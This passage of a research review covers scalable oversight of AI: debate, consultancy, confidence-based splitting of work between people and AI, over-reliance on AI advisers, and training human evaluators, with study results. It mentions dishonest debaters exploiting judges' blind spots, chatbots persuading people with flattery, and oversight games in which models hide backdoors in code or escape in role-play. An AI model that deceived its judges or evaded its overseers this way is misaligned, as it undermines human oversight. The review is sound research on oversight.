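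Suppose a debater claims to know the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The opponent says the total is wrong. The first debater must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the claimed total. If they do and the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong subtotal, and the first debater divides it again. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up in the list.

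*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theorem behind this idea. If both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Some of these problems are thought to take exponential time to solve directly.

Debate works only if the argument breaks into parts and the honest debater knows which part is wrong. Theorists have been working on the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate.

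The judge also has to evaluate the final step correctly. If the judge makes random errors on 10% of final steps, the honest debater still wins 90% of the time. But if the judge always misjudges a certain kind of step, a dishonest debater can win every time by choosing an answer whose error lies in a step of that kind.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. It also cites a 2025 suggestion by Irving and UK AISI that debates should have several judges. Having several judges would help if they made different errors, but not if they all misjudged the same step.

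### Debate in practice

The most encouraging early results came from debates about a text the judge couldn't see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a science-fiction story and asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations. In the consultancy version, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

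| What the judge had | AI judges correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but a more persuasive consultant made the judges less accurate.

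A genuine quotation from a hidden story gives the judge a new cue, so these results may show that debate helps retrieve evidence rather than that it helps judges reason. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this with AI judges on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, as in mathematics and logic questions, debate was little or no better than letting a weaker judge answer alone. When an article was hidden, judges who saw a debate did no better than judges who read the article.

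Consultancy is a weak comparison when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges were as easily convinced by its wrong choices as by its correct ones. They were much better at rejecting wrong choices when an opponent was present. Letting the consultant choose is closer to ordinary chatbot use, where, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

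A single adviser can also mislead people on subjects where they already hold a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. When a consultant argued against what mainstream judges believed, those judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Consultancy tended to raise judges' confidence whether or not they were right, while debate improved both accuracy and calibration.

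Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of trials, with 507 people, on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Because the people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, they could have improved by abandoning a mistaken belief and then guessing, so the debates may have taught them less than the 16-point rise suggests. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was far from statistically significant.

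AI judges gained less. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges didn't reliably help. When a panel's members were all alike, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. For people, the most accurate method in the study was a vote weighted by confidence, which reached 65.3%.

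### As the gap between judge and model grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the model. They had models play four games and gave each model one Elo rating as the overseer and another as the model trying to get past the overseer. In the debate game, the overseer was the judge. They used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general ability.

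Judges with higher general ability were better at judging debates on most of the question sets. Debaters' ratings stayed flat as their general ability rose, which Engels and colleagues expected because the two debaters work against each other. This is favourable because improving the judge helps, while improving the debaters doesn't make them harder to judge.

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the model were 400 Elo points ahead of the overseer. On Chatbot Arena, a gap of that size means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The estimates allow for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain works only if every link does, so if three links each succeed 80% of the time, the chain succeeds only 51% of the time.

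| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's large lead over the other games is mostly due to chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas guessing almost never wins the other games. At this gap, debate does less than two percentage points better than guessing, and the estimate moves closer to 50% as the gap widens. These figures come from lines fitted to results from old models that were only playing assigned roles. They are weak evidence about the exact numbers for current systems, but they don't support the idea that debate removes the limit set by the judge's ability.

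### Dividing the work between people and AI

An AI evaluator can also help by rating the items it judges well and leaving the rest to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied people and an AI rater checking facts in AI outputs. Choosing between the human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone.

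Some invented numbers show why the confidence has to be informative. Suppose an AI rater and a group of people each check 100 claims.

| Who checks | 80 claims where the AI is confident | 20 claims where it is unsure | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 95% right | 45% right | 85% right |
| People | 70% right | 70% right | 70% right |
| The AI on the 80, people on the 20 | 95% right | 70% right | 90% right |

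If the AI's confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy, the 20 claims sent to people would be a random sample, and the combination would be right only 82% of the time, worse than the AI alone. People should get a claim whenever the AI's chance of being right is below 70%, but this rule works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated. An AI that was right on 45% of the difficult claims but reported 75% confidence would keep them all. Correcting its confidence requires a set of claims with known answers, which a developer may not have for the qualities that are hardest to judge.

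*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found much less to gain from combining human and AI answers. It calibrated the confidence of the AI and of more than 420 people, then chose between their answers. This was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of the items, so even perfect choices would have added at most 8.9 points.

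### Over-reliance on advice

People and AI can also work on the same item together, but then the AI's opinion may replace the person's. Jain and colleagues found that a fact-checking assistant made people more accurate. But people relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, since a verdict could let them skip checking. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence, which gave them something to check.

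*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered questions about science, probability and logic, discussed five of them with a chatbot, and could then change their answers. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

| | Persuaded by the chatbot that was always right | Persuaded by the chatbot that was always wrong |
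|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people showed no sign that they could tell the two apart. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading them. Five discussions is a short time to get to know an adviser, but more practice would probably not help a rater who never finds out which advice was wrong.

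### Helpers with the same blind spots

An assistant adds little if it misses the same flaws as the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator catches 60 of 100 flawed outputs and an assistant catches 70. If their errors are independent, the assistant catches 28 of the 40 that the evaluator missed, and together they catch 88. If the assistant catches only 10 of those 40, together they catch 70, even though the assistant's own catch rate is the same.

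Shared blind spots can also make the rater too confident. Say that a rater thinks an output has a 70% chance of being sound, and that the assistant normally approves 95% of sound outputs and 30% of flawed ones. Its approval should raise the rater's estimate to:

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 88%

But if the assistant approves 95% of outputs with this kind of flaw, its approval carries no information, and the estimate should stay at 70%. A rater who relies on the assistant's usual record will still raise it to 88%.

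The risk is especially clear when the assistant is a copy of the policy. If the policy believes a false claim, a copy will probably approve it. Copies can still help, since models can often find mistakes in their own work when asked to check it, and the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were copies of the proposer. But training a policy against such a critic would tend to leave the mistakes that both miss. Using a model from another company may not solve the problem, since leading models made similar errors in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

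### Changing the answers or the evaluators

Developers can also train the policy itself to write answers that are easier to check. Leike describes an experiment in which one model was trained to solve school mathematics problems correctly, another to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small model to tell them apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately and needed less time. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, people became less accurate. But the checkable model solved fewer problems than it could have, and the training depended on knowing the right answers.

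Developers can also train the evaluators. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted detailed descriptions of short videos. A model drafted each description, a trained annotator wrote a critique, and the model revised the draft until the annotator was satisfied. A reviewer then checked the result.

Untrained workers often lacked the concepts for what they saw. They described a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while zooming the opposite way, as a "weird warping effect", and thought a building was round because a fisheye lens had bent its outline. Cen and colleagues recruited people with experience of making films, games or animations, and tested them on more than 150 videos. Annotators could see reviewers' corrections and appeal them. This resembles the practice with clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein recommend.

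Annotators usually needed six weeks to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. This training was the project's largest single cost and the main reason it stopped at about 4,000 videos.

The quality of the critiques greatly affected the models trained with them. Cen and colleagues deliberately damaged some critiques, trained a model on each version, and tested how often it preferred the corrected description to the draft, where guessing would give 50%.

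| Critiques used in training | Correct preferences |
|---|---|
| Trained annotators, with a reviewer's check | 89.8% |
| Trained annotators, without the check | 73.1% |
| Suggested fixes removed | 67.2% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% |
| Some necessary corrections removed | 56.6% |
| Errors added | 47.1% |

The same project's annotators and reviewers decided which descriptions were correct, so the test can't reveal mistakes that they all missed.

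### A new cue or only more confidence?

A new cue raises Youden's index by letting an evaluator approve more good outputs, fewer bad ones, or both. Extra confidence in the policy's work raises approval of good and bad outputs alike. A lone adviser mostly has this second effect. Elasky and colleagues found that judges who heard only from the proposer became more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

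Evaluators got the clearest new cues from quotations from a hidden text and from months of training. Critiques of code and puzzles also gave them new cues, as long as the critic could see more than the evaluator and the evaluator checked the critic's claims.

| Kind of help | Cue it can supply | What the evaluator must still judge | When it adds little or only confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Where a flaw may be | Whether the flaw is real and how much it matters | The evaluator repeats the critic's verdict without checking it |
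| Debate | Evidence and objections from an opponent | The point that remains in dispute | The judge already has the evidence, or always misjudges that kind of point |
| Dividing items by confidence | None, but each item goes to whoever is more likely to judge it correctly | The items assigned to them | People and AI are wrong about the same items |
| AI fact-checking assistant | Sources the evaluator had not seen | Whether the sources support the claim | It also displays a verdict, and the evaluator adopts it |
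| Training for evaluators | Distinctions they had not learned to see | The whole output | The trainers can't see the flaw either |
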